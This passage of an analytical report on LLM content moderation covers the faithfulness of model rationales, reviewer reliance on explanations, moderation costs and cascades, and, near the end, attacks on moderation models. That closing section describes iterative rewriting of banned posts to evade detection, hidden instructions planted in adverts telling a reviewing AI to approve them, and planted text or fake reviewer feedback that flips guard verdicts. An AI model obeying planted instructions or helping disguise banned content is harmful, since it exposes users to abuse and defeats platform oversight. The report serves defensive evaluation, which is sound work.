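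A stable verdict doesn't prove that the reasoning had no effect, since several sound arguments can lead to the same conclusion. Na's other test provides stronger evidence. Na trained a simple classifier to read the verdict from the model's internal values at the end of its reasoning, then ran the classifier on values from near the start. It gave the same verdict with almost the same confidence, which suggests that the verdict was fixed before the model wrote most of the reasons.

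Reasoning can even lower accuracy. In *ExPO-HM* (2025), models that explained hateful memes before labelling them generally did worse than a model trained to label them directly, until the researchers developed a special training method. At Meta, however, rewarding sound reasoning during training appeared to improve the verdicts. Na acknowledges that the usual tests for chatbot screening may be too easy for reasoning to improve the results. A platform therefore can't assume that writing reasons makes a model more or less accurate, and has to compare models that do and don't write them on its own policy.

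### Consistent reasons for wrong verdicts

Rationales usually support their verdicts, whether or not the verdicts are correct. In *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation* (2026), researchers masked the words that named the verdict in each rationale and trained a classifier to guess the verdict from the rest, which it did correctly about 97.6% of the time. But its guesses were scored against the model's own verdicts, so a well-argued rationale for a wrong verdict counted as a success. A reviewer will therefore learn little about whether a verdict is right from how well the rationale supports it.

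Models can also give similar reasons for opposite verdicts. *Policy Over Purpose* (2026) tested how models handle slurs that the targeted group has reclaimed. Different models' rationales were very similar in wording and meaning, scoring about 0.91 out of 1 on average, even where their labels differed. Texts on the same subject tend to score high on such measures, so the figure partly reflects shared vocabulary. In ModerationBench, by contrast, models that disagreed tended to cite different rules.

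In *Argument-Based Consistency in Toxicity Explanations of LLMs*, Mothilal, Roy and colleagues (2025) asked three Llama models and one from Mistral whether a text was toxic and why. They then showed each model its own reasons and asked whether these were enough. Llama 70B, the largest model, answered yes for more than 90% of texts. Llama 8B answered yes for about 40 to 60%, but then gave further reasons at least 80% of the time. The other two models often repeated that the text was toxic without answering the question.

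For texts that a model had called toxic, the researchers also presented each reason separately and asked whether it would be enough by itself. They argue that it should be, since one violation makes a text toxic. On a scale from 0 to 1, Llama 8B averaged 0.36 and the other models mostly scored below 0.15. The low scores are partly due to a fault in the test. "The caption mentions a religious group" and "the caption compares people to vermin" may add up to hate speech although neither is enough alone, and a model that gives that answer has applied the rule correctly. Failing to answer the question at all is harder to excuse. The models tested are small or ageing, so current ones may well do better.

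A rationale can also leave out the evidence. Kath and colleagues describe research in which LLMs softened or censored toxic phrases when they explained why a text was harmful. A reviewer who read such a rationale instead of the post would miss the words most relevant to the decision.

Some designs produce explanations only on request. *Efficient Safety Guardrails through Latent Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning with On-Demand Trace Reconstruction* (2026) describes a model that reaches its verdict without writing any reasoning and can later reconstruct an explanation from its internal values. This would save a platform from paying for explanations that nobody reads. One person checked 100 reconstructions and found that most kept the meaning of the reasoning a teacher model had supplied for training, and that their conclusions generally matched the verdicts. But the check compared the reconstructions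 with another model's reasoning, so it doesn't show that they describe how this model reached its verdicts.

### Whether explanations help reviewers

There is little direct evidence on professional reviewers. Hu and Lee cite a 2024 study by Calabrese and colleagues in which structured explanations made human moderators faster without reducing their accuracy. Other studies have mostly tested members of the public, often on tasks other than moderation.

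The study closest to moderation is a preregistered experiment by Guo, Hartline and colleagues (2026), in *ComplLLM*. They recruited 232 people online and asked them to judge whether each of 28 conversations with a chatbot was toxic. The correct answer was the majority view of a large and varied pool of raters. Participants always saw how one demographic group within that pool had labelled the conversation. They judged seven conversations with no further help and seven with each of three kinds of assistance.

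| Help shown with the conversation | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 49.8% |
| A model's prediction, with no reasons | 48.2% |
| Cues from an existing text-analysis method | 48.0% |
| Cues from a model trained to find what the group's label had missed | 60.9% |

Showing participants the model's prediction did not help them, even though the model was more accurate than they were. The specially trained model did help, by pointing out relevant things in the conversation that the group's label didn't already reflect. These cues may have worked because they didn't defend a verdict. Participants started at about 50% accuracy on a yes-or-no question, so they had plenty of room to improve, and trained reviewers might gain less.

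Explanations that argue for a verdict have a worse record. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), people who saw only an AI prediction followed it more often when it was right than when it was wrong. Adding an LLM's explanation made them follow predictions more often, but their reliance on wrong predictions grew at least as much as their reliance on right ones, and average accuracy did not improve. Reviewers are there to catch the model's mistakes, so the main danger for a platform in showing them a rationale is that a fluent one will make those mistakes harder to catch.

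*Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) found that explanations helped people answer questions from the LSAT, the admission test for American law schools. Those who saw an LLM's explanation answered 72.5% correctly, compared with 48.5% for those who saw only its prediction and 60% for the model alone. When the model was wrong, however, people who saw its explanation answered correctly only 47.5% of the time.

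One likely reason for the difference is that an LSAT question contains everything a person needs to answer it, so a careful reader can follow the explanation and find the faulty step. Some moderation decisions are like this, as when a reviewer can see whether a caption attacks believers for their faith. But no explanation can supply a missing fact, such as whether Hillside Rescue is registered.

Sources may help with missing facts. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), explanations made people more likely to accept an LLM's answers, right or wrong. Links to sources made them more likely to accept right answers and less likely to accept wrong ones. However, research reviewed in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) found that people seldom follow such links. A reviewer with hundreds of posts to check would probably follow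 even fewer. Showing the shelter's entry in the register next to the advert would be better than linking to the register.

### Help for people who report illegal posts

The European Union's Digital Services Act (DSA) requires platforms to let people report illegal content, and a report must explain why the content is illegal. Few users know the law well enough to do this. *AI at the Front Lines of Platform Governance* (Sekwenz, Biswas and colleagues, 2026) tested whether an LLM could help them.

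The study covered 450 people living in Germany, each of whom looked through an imitation social media feed of 12 posts. Two were illegal under German law. Participants had to report them, choose the legal provision that each one broke and explain their choice. The researchers randomly divided participants into three groups of 150. The first worked without AI help. The second saw a single suggested provision with a short rationale. The third saw arguments for and against several provisions, with none selected in advance. In the two assisted groups, the advice was right for one illegal post and deliberately wrong for the other.

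| | One suggestion with a rationale | Arguments for and against |
|---|---|---|
| Correct provision when the advice was right | 86.7% | 82.0% |
| Correct provision when the advice was wrong | 46.0% | 74.0% |
| Median time when the advice was right | 204 seconds | 236 seconds |

When the advice was wrong, more than half the people who saw a single suggestion chose the wrong provision. The other group did so much less often, even though the software gave stronger arguments for the wrong provision than for the alternatives. The difference between the groups was greatest for plausible mistakes, such as suggesting the law on incitement to crime for a post that broke the law on hate speech. It was smaller for suggestions unrelated to the post, which people were better at rejecting anyway.

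The small advantage of the single suggestion when the advice was right could be due to chance. If it is real, the two designs would produce the same number of correct reports when the assistant is right about 86% of the time. Showing the arguments on both sides would do better below that accuracy, and the single suggestion would do slightly better above it. The single suggestion would also save time with a more accurate assistant, but users would find the remaining errors harder to notice.

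Choosing a better provision did not lead people to write better explanations. Two raters scored the participants' own reasons for completeness, depth and overall quality, and found no reliable difference between the three groups. The results therefore don't support the claim in the paper's abstract that a single suggestion can make users' reasons worse. The arguments didn't make people more restrained either. Among participants whose advice pointed to an overly broad provision, 92% of those who saw arguments on both sides asked for a severe penalty such as removal, compared with 82% of those who saw one suggestion, though this difference could also be due to chance.

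Sekwenz and colleagues compared accuracy only between the two assisted groups, so the study doesn't establish whether either kind of help was better than none. Its participants also spent more than three minutes on a decision, while reviewers often have 10 to 30 seconds, which is hardly enough to read arguments about several rules. A platform could reserve this format for doubtful cases and appeals. On routine posts, it could at least ask reviewers for their own verdict before showing them the model's, though none of these studies tested that.

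### Whether users find decisions fairer

There is even less evidence about users whose posts a platform has removed. Huang cites research in which explanations affected how fair users thought moderation was. Huang also cites a study in which users who received an explanation for a removal were less likely to have posts removed later, which suggests that people learn the rules from explanations. But the explanations in that study came from moderators, and an accurate explanation would presumably teach the rules better than an invented one.

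Huang also cites findings that people consider LLM explanations fluent, persuasive and convincing. These qualities would help a user accept a decision whether or not it was correct. If Hillside Rescue believed the rationale about registration numbers, it might never appeal. A platform that measured success by user satisfaction or by a fall in appeals could mistake this for an improvement.

Huang accepts that LLM explanations are unreliable in some cases, and suggests that people could decide hard cases and have an LLM write up the reasons. LLMs seem to do this well, even when they would have struggled to decide the case. Experts would save time and could correct the draft before it went out. But if a model can write a good explanation for a verdict that somebody else supplied, a good explanation is poor evidence that the verdict is right. *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation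 of Social Issues* (2025), an audit of how chatbots explain their refusals, found that models gave inconsistent reasons for similar content, and its researchers declined to take those reasons at face value.

### Reasons that a reader can check

LLMs explain better than classifiers in the sense that they produce readable text that names a rule. Neither this advantage nor the DSA's requirement that platforms give reasons for their decisions makes the text true.

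A defender of LLM moderation can reply that a reason may be useful even if it did not cause the verdict. People, including human moderators, routinely justify decisions after making them. If the stated reason is correct and justifies the removal under the site's rules, the removal was right, however the model arrived at it. Otherwise, the shelter has something specific to dispute.

This is largely convincing for reviewers and users, if they can check the reason quickly. The site could require every rationale to quote the exact clause and the exact words of the advert that break it. Ordinary software could then confirm that both quotations exist. The Hillside rationale would have failed, because no clause mentions a registration number. This check wouldn't establish whether the clause applies to the quoted words, but a reviewer could answer that much smaller question in 30 seconds.

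The reply doesn't work for the auditor. Suppose many sellers on the site break a minor rule about describing an item's condition, but the model mainly removes adverts from sellers with foreign names. Each removal could come with a true reason and an accurate quotation, and so pass the check. To find the pattern, the auditor would have to run the same advert under different names and compare the verdicts.

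## What a verdict costs

On a large platform, a cheap filter clears most posts before an LLM or a reviewer sees them. The average cost of moderating a post therefore has three parts:

cost per post = c_filter + r × c_LLM + h × c_human

Every post passes through the filter, at a cost of c_filter each. A share r of posts goes on to the LLM at c_LLM each, and a share h reaches a person at c_human each. Engineers call this arrangement a cascade. The two shares often affect the total cost more than the gap between c_LLM and c_human, which advocates of LLM moderation usually point to.

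### The price of a request

Providers charge for the tokens a model reads and charge much more for each token it writes. In late 2026, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, a Google model built for high volumes, cost $0.30 per million input tokens and $2.50 per million output tokens. Input that Google had already processed and cached, or stored for reuse, cost $0.03 per million tokens. A platform that puts its policy at the start of every prompt can therefore send the policy with each post for a tenth of the normal input price, plus a small storage fee.

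Suppose a policy is 3,000 words long, about the length of Bluesky's, or 4,000 tokens. The table shows the price of each part of a request at Flash-Lite's rates. An image is assumed to take 560 tokens, Google's figure for one of its other models, and the remaining token counts are rough assumptions.

| Part of the request | Tokens | Cost per million posts |
|---|---|---|
| Policy, cached | 4,000 | $120 |
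| Instructions and the post's text | 200 | $60 |
| Short verdict | 20 | $50 |
| One image | 560 | $168 |
| Rationale of about 75 words | 100 | $250 |
| Reasoning before the verdict | 500 | $1,250 |

A bare verdict on a text post needs only the first three rows, so a million such verdicts cost $230. Adding an image, a rationale and reasoning raises the total to about $1,900, and over four fifths of that pays for the text the model generates.

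Caching cuts the cost of including a long policy in the prompt by about 90%. A policy as long as Meta's, at 26,300 words, would cost about $1,050 per million posts with caching and $10,500 without it. But caching works only if the text stays the same from one post to the next. Majumdar and colleagues paid $494 to label 4,000 posts when they picked new examples for each post, more than four times the cost of using a fixed set of typical examples. Information about the user can't be reused for other people's posts either. The prompt that Liu and colleagues used at Meta included the account's name, biography, country, follower count and recent posts, and any pictures in those posts would add to the cost.

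*Toxic Ink on Immutable Paper* (2025), a study of messages stored on the Ethereum blockchain, compared the cost of using several models to judge the same 1,000-byte message. Gemma 3 27B took under a second and cost $0.000035, while Gemini 2.5 Pro took nearly seven seconds and cost $0.0045. At Google's listed price, processing the message accounts for less than a tenth of Gemini's cost, so most of the rest was presumably for reasoning. A platform can avoid much of this expense by asking for reasoning only when somebody needs it. *Nemotron 3.5 Content Safety Moderator* (Singh, Doshi and colleagues, 2026) describes a compact NVIDIA model that returns a quick label by default and writes its reasoning on request, for example for an audit.

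The choice of model matters just as much. The bare verdicts that cost $230 with Flash-Lite would cost about $144 at the prices in OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 Luna*, and about $4,000 with the much stronger GPT-6.2 Astra at the prices in OpenAI's *Flagship models*. *GMP* (2026), a benchmark in which posts can break several rules at once, concludes that mid-sized models can handle most routine traffic. But one of the models it recommends averaged an F1 of only 0.58 on one of the benchmark's two tasks, so a platform should test that advice on its own posts.

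Prices can also go up. Willison, in *Gemini 3.5 Flash*, noted a sharp increase when Google released that model in 2026. Its input price of $1.50 per million tokens was three times that of Gemini 3 Flash Preview. Google's newer Gemini 3.7 Flash costs half as much, but its price will double at the end of December 2026. Google and OpenAI offer discounts of up to half for requests that can wait. These discounts suit reviews of old posts better than checks on new ones, since a harmful new post may stay up while the request waits.

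### The price of a person

The most direct comparison with paid reviewers comes from Zefr, a company that checks whether videos are suitable for adverts to appear beside. This work, called brand safety, differs a little from ordinary moderation because an advertiser may want to avoid a video that breaks no platform rule. *AI vs. Human Moderators* (Levi, Levi and colleagues, 2025) tested six models on 1,500 videos from TikTok, YouTube, Facebook and Instagram. The videos covered three subjects: drugs, alcohol and tobacco; death, injury and war; and content for children. Reviewers watched up to the first minute of each video, and the models received the same minute along with its text and a transcript.

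| | Precision | Recall | F1 | Total cost | Cost per video |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.94 | 0.83 | 0.87 | $419 | 28 cents |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.92 | 0.85 | 0.88 | $25 | 1.7 cents |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 0.86 | 0.96 | 0.90 | $28 | 1.9 cents |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.84 | 0.98 | 0.91 | $56 | 3.8 cents |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite | 0.87 | 0.95 | 0.91 | $28 | 1.8 cents |
| Llama 3.2 11B | 0.87 | 0.86 | 0.86 | $459 | 31 cents |
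| Reviewers | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.98 | $974 | 65 cents |

Flash-Lite cost about a thirty-fifth as much as the reviewers and found nearly as many of the risky videos, but it wrongly flagged many more safe ones. Some of the models' mistakes were crude. For example, two models misclassified a lawn-care video titled "grass dealer" as being about drugs.

The comparison probably makes the reviewers look more accurate than they are. Their own labels, some corrected by a senior colleague, served as the correct answers, and their scores came from that colleague's check of a sample. A senior reviewer who can see the first decision is likely to agree with it more often than one who can't. The test also favours the models in one way, because precision tends to be higher when more of the videos are risky, and 55% of these were. All six models are now old, so current ones may well have narrowed the gap in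 accuracy.

Pictures accounted for about 99% of the cost of running Flash-Lite. Using only text lowered its F1 from 0.91 to 0.86 overall, and from 0.90 to 0.81 on death, injury and war. A platform could send pictures only for subjects where they make a large difference.

The models also seem to have cost more than necessary. Levi and colleagues allowed them to answer only "yes" or "no", yet Gemini 2.0 Flash wrote about 42 tokens per video, which suggests that it answered dozens of separate questions and read the video again for each one. Asking all the questions at once would be much cheaper, but it might lower accuracy, as it did when Google put several policies into one prompt.

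### Filling in the formula

Suppose a reviewer takes 30 seconds to check a text post and costs the platform $18 an hour. Each review then costs 15 cents. A realistic price for the LLM is one cent per post, roughly what Majumdar and colleagues paid to run Gemini 3.5 Flash with the full Bluesky policy and the posts' images.

The filter costs almost nothing by comparison. *BELLS-O* (2026), a benchmark of systems that screen chatbot conversations, measured a safety model with 0.6 billion parameters at two milliseconds per text when it processed texts in large batches. On a graphics processor rented at $1.50 an hour, that comes to about 83 cents per million texts. If 2.5% of posts go on to the LLM and 0.5% reach a person, a million posts cost the following:

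| Arrangement | Filter | LLM | People | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People judge everything | – | – | $150,000 | $150,000 |
| LLM judges everything, people 0.5% | – | $10,000 | $750 | $10,750 |
| Filter first, LLM 2.5%, people 0.5% | $1 | $250 | $750 | $1,001 |

In the last arrangement, human review accounts for three quarters of the cost even though people see only one post in 200. Halving the LLM's price would save $125, while halving the number of posts that need a person would save $375. A more expensive model could therefore reduce the total cost if it resolved more of the doubtful cases.

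The filter is much less useful when the LLM is cheap. Flash-Lite could give a bare verdict on every post and its image for about $400 per million posts, or $1,150 with the same human reviews. The cost with reviews is only slightly more than that of the cascade with the better model, and no filter would discard posts before they reached the LLM. It is unclear whether Flash-Lite is accurate enough, since Majumdar and colleagues' results came from a larger model in the same family.

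These filter prices assume heavy traffic. When the same small model in *BELLS-O* handled one text at a time, on a faster processor, the cost rose about 150-fold. A small forum can't fill a batch of 512 posts, and a processor rented around the clock at $1.50 an hour costs about $1,080 a month whether or not anyone posts. Flash-Lite could judge about 4.7 million text posts for that money. So smaller sites will usually find it cheaper to pay per request, or to run a small model such as CoPE on a graphics card they already own.

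### From Google's adverts to TikTok's videos

Google built an early cascade of this kind for image adverts. Qiao, Dogra and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Up LLM Reviews for Google Ads Content Moderation*, began with 400 million images collected over 30 days and a policy against sexual and other material unsuitable for families. Their software selected images that resembled known violations, came from accounts with past violations, or scored highly with an older model. It then removed duplicates and inactive adverts and sampled the rest for variety. About 400,000 images, one in a thousand, reached the LLM.

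The software copied each of the LLM's verdicts to near-identical images, which doubled the number of adverts labelled as violating. This saves a great deal of work, but it also copies the LLM's mistakes. The software then used the labelled images to search for the next round of candidates. The system labelled about twice as many images as an older model, with better precision, and helped prevent more than 15% of users' views of image adverts that broke this policy.

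Qiao and colleagues considered it impractical to run an LLM on every image. At Flash-Lite's current price, a verdict without an explanation for all 400 million images would cost about $160,000, which is not much for Google's advertising business. Speed and a lack of spare computing capacity could still be obstacles, but cost is now a weaker reason to filter so heavily.

Video needs far more computing, and TikTok receives hundreds of millions of uploads a day. *Filter-And-Refine* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) describes a cascade that TikTok uses for them. Its filter turns each new video into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for similar videos, and compares it with a bank of "seed" videos known to be risky. Clustering software picks some of the seeds, and annotators choose others by hand. Only videos that resemble a seed go on to the next stage. The filter needs no labelled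 training data, and staff can add a seed for a new trend without retraining.

Videos that pass the filter go to a fine-tuned model with 7 billion parameters. It takes the frames and a question about a possible violation, answers "yes" or "no", and produces a score with the same softmax formula as Shieldstral. TikTok trained it on 300,000 examples, split equally among video captions, moderation decisions and general questions about images. Training took about 20 hours on eight processors.

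The paper reports that the model improved F1 by 66.5% over a traditional classifier. This is a rise of 24.5 points, from 36.8 to 61.3 on a scale of 100. Before any fine-tuning, the LLM scored 31.3, worse than the classifier, so the improvement came from TikTok's own training data as much as from the LLM's general abilities. The fine-tuned model scored slightly lower with a definition of the violation in the prompt (60.8) than without one (61.3), which suggests that it relied mostly on its training and not on the wording of the rule.

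TikTok then tested the cascade live on 12 kinds of violation. Automatic actions rose by an average of 41%, ranging from 22% to 66% depending on the violation. Precision across the system improved by 19%, so TikTok did not get the extra actions simply by lowering its standards. The fine-tuned model needed 2% as much human-labelled data as the traditional classifier.

The filter stopped 97.5% of videos, and Wang and colleagues put the computing power used at 1.5% of what running the LLM on every video would take. Both figures imply a very large saving, but they are hard to reconcile. If 2.5% of videos reach the LLM, the LLM alone should use about 2.5% of the computing power, and the filter must add something. The videos that reach the LLM may need less computing power than average, but the paper doesn't explain the difference.

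The greater concern is what the filter discards. A violation that the filter misses never reaches the LLM, so the two stages multiply:

overall recall = filter's recall × LLM's recall

If the filter passes 80% of violations and the LLM catches 75% of those, the system catches 60%. Even a perfect LLM could not raise that above 80%. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the filter may cause missed violations, but they don't report its recall, and their 50,000 test videos had all passed through it. The F1 of 61.3 therefore measures only the second stage. The misses are likely to include new kinds of harm, because a filter that selects videos by their resemblance to known ones is best at finding familiar kinds.

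TikTok could measure the problem by having people review a random sample of discarded videos, but this is expensive when violations are rare. If one discarded video in a thousand broke a rule, finding each one would cost about $650 at Zefr's price of 65 cents per review. A platform has to pay for some of these checks anyway, or it won't know whether its savings come from better filtering or from missing more harm.

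### Smaller models for all the traffic

The alternative to filtering is to make the model cheap enough to run on every post. *UNIVID* (2026) describes a video moderation model built on a 7-billion-parameter language model, a size its developers chose partly to handle a platform's full traffic. TikTok had run a language model of the same size only on the 2.5% of videos that passed its filter.

Platforms can also use distillation, in which a large "teacher" model trains a much smaller "student". The student learns from the correct labels and also learns to match the teacher's probabilities, which show how close each case was. In *MatchLM2Lite*, Fan, Zhu and colleagues (2026) used this method at TikTok to detect videos that copy someone else's work with little change. Their student model also learned to imitate the teacher's internal representation of each pair of videos.

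| Model | F1 | Recall at 80% precision |
|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 79.1 | 75.9% |
| Student, trained by the teacher | 77.1 | 66.9% |
| Student, trained on labels alone | 74.5 | 57.2% |
| Student with a larger image component, trained on labels alone | 75.5 | 69.8% |

The student's F1 was only two points lower than the teacher's. At the precision TikTok wanted in practice, though, the student missed a third of the copied videos, while the teacher missed a quarter. Fan and colleagues argue that the teacher improved the student more than making it bigger did. The table supports this for F1, but the bigger student, trained without a teacher, had better recall at 80% precision. Distillation was still the cheaper way to get most of the improvement.

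The paper reports that the student needs 35 times less computing than the teacher, though its own measurements, 25.4 trillion operations per check for the teacher and 0.86 trillion for the student, give a factor of about 30. The student now scores every new video, at an average of 2,800 requests a second, or roughly 240 million a day. TikTok recommends likely copies less often instead of removing them. In a two-week test, views of copied videos were 2.5% lower than with an older model that used only images, and users spent about as much time in the app.

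Livestreams are harder to moderate cheaply because the platform has to keep checking them. Fan and colleagues tested their models on 20-second clips, and a stream split into clips of that length would need 180 checks an hour. On these clips, the distilled student reached 68.8% recall at 80% precision, compared with 71.8% for the teacher and 60.1% for a student trained on labels alone. *From Failure Taxonomy to Intervention* (2026), which describes a model for a large video and livestreaming platform, argues that outside providers give a platform too little control over cost and delay. It also criticises systems that reduce sound to a transcript, because a transcript omits any evidence in the audio besides the words.

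A distilled student is cheap partly because it does only one job. It cannot take a revised policy as input, so a rule change may require collecting new labels and retraining the teacher, then the student. TikTok's student also does not explain its scores. A platform that uses distillation to save money gives up much of the easy adaptation and explanation that made LLMs attractive.

System One models, the type that Yadav tested, are meant to keep some of that flexibility. They read a written rule or a set of past cases but return only a choice, probability or score, which makes them quick and cheap. Yadav reported a cost of $0.000025 per comment, or $25 per million, about a ninth of the price of Flash-Lite's bare verdicts. Mazzoni and Failla (2026) tested two such models, Jev and Laya, in *Benchmarking System One Models in Online Moderation*.

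Jev was 87% accurate at separating safe posts from unsafe ones on a text version of ModerationBench when it was given five similar past decisions. It was highly confident about 72% of the posts and right about 94% of those. If the results held on live traffic, a platform could let Jev decide those posts and send only the remaining 28% to an LLM or a person. But 30% of the test posts were unsafe, far more than on Bluesky. Jev also reads only text, so another model had to describe the images, which would add to the cost.

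The models were much worse at applying a community's own rules. In a test using pairs of Reddit comments, one comment in each pair broke a rule, so always answering "no rules broken" would be right half the time. Jev was right 48% of the time when it saw only the written rules and 54% when it also saw past decisions. GPT-5.2, a far larger model, reached only 58% at best, so some of the difficulty lies in the task. Laya did worse than Jev in most tests, and its confidence was a poor guide to whether it was right. It gave confident answers for 19% of the ModerationBench posts, and 63% of those answers were correct.

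### What the bill leaves out

Training a model costs little compared with labelling its examples. At $1.50 an hour for each processor, TikTok's 20 hours of training on eight processors would cost $240. If each of its 100,000 moderation labels cost 65 cents, as at Zefr, the labels would cost $65,000. Using fewer labels may therefore matter more to TikTok than shortening the training. A platform that puts its policy in a prompt avoids most of this expense but still needs expert labels to test the prompt.

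A platform needs to test its moderation model repeatedly, because verdicts can change with a new model version or a small edit to the policy. Providers also withdraw products. OpenAI has closed fine-tuning to new customers, and existing customers will lose their fine-tuned models when OpenAI retires the base models. A platform that moderates with one of these models will have to switch to another and test everything again. The price of each request is the easiest figure to find and tends to dominate comparisons, but *Efficient Toxicity Detection in Gaming Chats* (2025) also counts training costs and the reviewer hours saved.

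Wrong decisions cost money as well. At the error rates used earlier for Gemini on Bluesky, a million posts would produce about 32,900 flags, 14,800 of them wrong, and 8,900 missed violations. Suppose 5% of users with flagged posts appeal and a person spends five minutes on each appeal. At $18 an hour, the appeals would cost about $2,500, a quarter of the $10,000 that the verdicts cost.

The mistakes themselves belong in the calculation too:

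full cost per post = processing cost + (share wrongly flagged × cost of a wrong flag) + (share missed × cost of a missed violation)

If each mistake cost one dollar, the mistakes in those million posts would add $23,700, more than twice the price of the verdicts. Most of this may never appear on the platform's bill, because the harm falls on the people who use it. A seller can lose a legitimate advert to a wrong removal, and a missed threat harms the person it targets.

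### When a person is cheaper

Human reviewers are cheaper than a model overall if the errors they avoid would have cost more than the extra spending on review. At Zefr, Flash-Lite's precision and recall imply about 158 errors on the 1,500 videos, compared with 41 for the reviewers. The reviewers cost $946 more and made 117 fewer errors, which is about $8 per error avoided. They would be the better choice for an advertiser who would lose more than $8 from a typical mistake, though the difference in accuracy may be smaller with a current model.

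A platform can pay people to review only some of the model's decisions. If a reviewer always decided correctly and cost 15 cents per post, checking Gemini's flags on a random sample of Bluesky posts would cost about 33 cents for each wrong flag caught. Checking the posts that Gemini had cleared would cost about $16 for each violation found, because fewer than one in a hundred broke a rule. Human review is therefore good value for confirming removals, but not for searching through everything else unless a single miss could do serious harm. Bachar and colleagues set the cost of a review at between 40% and 90% of the cost of a mistake, so no mistake in their analysis cost more than two and a half times as much as a review. That limit is far too low for a missed threat or a wrongly suspended business account.

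Small sites may not recover the cost of setting up a model. If an expert spends 40 hours writing and testing a prompt at $50 an hour, the setup costs $2,000, enough to pay for about 13,000 human reviews at 15 cents each. A forum with a thousand doubtful posts a month would need over a year to break even, and one with volunteer moderators would save their time but no money.

An LLM also saves no money on posts that a person has to examine anyway. If someone must look up Hillside Rescue's registration, the classified-ads site pays for both the model and the person, so it would do better to send such adverts straight to the person.

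## Disguised posts, planted instructions and unstable verdicts

The error rates behind these cost estimates come from tests in which one version of a model judged each post once, and few of the posts were written to get past it. On a live platform, some people rewrite a banned post until it gets through, and others add text meant to influence the model. Even when nobody interferes, a verdict can change because an engineer rewords the prompt or the provider replaces the model.

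### Disguised posts

People have long used coded words and altered spellings and images to hide banned material from automatic filters. Readers who know the conventions still understand the post. An LLM should handle such posts better than a keyword list, because it can use the rest of the sentence to work out what a strange word means.

*EvoHarmBench* (Jian, Cui and colleagues, 2026) tests LLMs on 5,002 disguised Chinese posts from shopping, social media and local-services platforms. The posts include spam, abuse, pornography and gambling adverts, and all had got past a platform's moderation before users reported them. Seven leading LLMs, including GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, missed 38% of them on average. Because the researchers chose posts that had already got past moderation, this figure overstates how often the models would miss an ordinary violation.

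The researchers then had another LLM rewrite the posts over twelve rounds, using the moderating model's verdicts and reasons to improve each attempt. The seven models missed 80% of the final versions. GPT-5.5's miss rate rose from 32% to 73%. The rewriter's success usually rose fastest in the early rounds. Abuse was the hardest category to disguise, with a miss rate of 63%, compared with 92% for pornography.

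A rewrite counted as a success only if an LLM judged that readers could still recognise its harmful meaning. People who checked a sample agreed with the LLM on 84% of the rewrites counted as successes. They also saw harmful meaning in 77% of those that had got past the model being tested but that the LLM had judged too obscure. These figures don't support the conclusion Jian and colleagues draw from them, that their result is a lower bound. If the same shares held for the seven leading models, the true success rate could be anywhere from about 67%, counting only confirmed successes, to at most 82%, adding those wrongly excluded. That is still very high.

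The miss rate also depends on which model rewrites the posts. Gemini 3.1 Pro missed 40% of the posts, instead of 73%, when a weaker model rewrote them. It missed only 12% when GPT-5.5 was the rewriter, mainly because GPT-5.5 usually refused or wrote something harmless.

Ordinary training was a poor defence against disguised posts. Jian and colleagues fine-tuned three small models on 5,000 posts from a live moderation system. One model's miss rate fell from 92% to 89%, and the other two did not improve. Training on disguised posts might work better, at least until people start disguising them in new ways.

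A platform can also limit what evaders learn from each attempt. The rewriting software received the model's reasons every time, while a real user may learn only that a post has disappeared. Detailed explanations help honest users correct their posts but also help evaders. A platform could reasonably give less detail to an account that keeps resubmitting versions of the same banned advert.

### Instructions planted in a post

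An LLM receives the policy and the post as one stream of text, so a user can write part of a post as an instruction to the model. This is called prompt injection. Some older kinds of software face a similar attack, but they can enforce a boundary between commands and data. *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (2026) reports that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre distinguishes prompt injection from attacks of that kind. Because an LLM can follow a new policy written in ordinary language, it can also follow instructions planted in a post.

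In December 2025, Unit 42, the threat research team at the security company Palo Alto Networks, reported an attempt of this kind against an AI system that reviews adverts. A web page selling "military glasses" at a fake discount contained hidden instructions for the reviewing system to approve it. One page contained 24 such attempts. Unit 42 knew of no confirmed case in which the method had worked on an ad-review system in use.

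Nobody has good figures for how often people plant instructions in social media posts. Google looked for planted instructions in a collection of two to three billion web pages a month, according to Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild*, but the search covered blogs, forums and comment sections, not social media. Khodayari and Acharya's *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (2026) found that about 70% of the instructions planted in web pages were in parts that a browser doesn't display. A platform that reviews adverts could therefore avoid many planted instructions by giving the model only what a person would see.

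*Fooling LLM Safety Guards into Judging the Wrong Text* (Kanwat, 2026) tested five small and mid-sized safety models, including Shieldstral and gpt-oss-safeguard, on harmful requests that they normally flagged. Plain instructions got at most 7% of the requests past four of the models and 20% past the fifth. The most effective planted text for each model got at least 93% through. Even gpt-oss-safeguard failed, although it receives its policy in a separate part of the prompt that is meant to take precedence.

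Adding a warning about such text to Shieldstral's policy did not stop the attack. Retraining the model cut the success rate of similar attacks from 75% to about 1%, but a program that could see the retrained model's scores and keep trying still got 47 of 50 requests through. A platform should therefore keep its scores private and limit repeated attempts. Kanwat used requests of the kind people send to chatbots, so the rates may differ for social media posts.

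Susceptibility to planted instructions also varies between models. *OI-Bench* (2026) planted directives among the answers to multiple-choice questions. In one set of tests, the directives' success rate never exceeded 4% for Claude Haiku 4.5 but reached 26% for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite.

A platform can add a separate filter for planted instructions, but Chen, Yin and colleagues write in *Beyond Over-Refusal* (2026) that most are either slow or block too much harmless text. Blocking too much is hard to avoid. Unit 42's article, for example, quotes many malicious prompts to warn readers about them, so a filter that blocked every text containing a malicious prompt would block the article too.

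Text planted outside the post can also mislead a model. *Whitewashing Hate, Smearing Harmless Content* (2026) describes how made-up feedback from a supposed reviewer can make an LLM change a correct verdict, so that it clears hate speech or flags a harmless post. A platform that includes reviewers' notes or users' complaints in its model's input has to consider who could have written them.

### Changing the prompt, the run or the version

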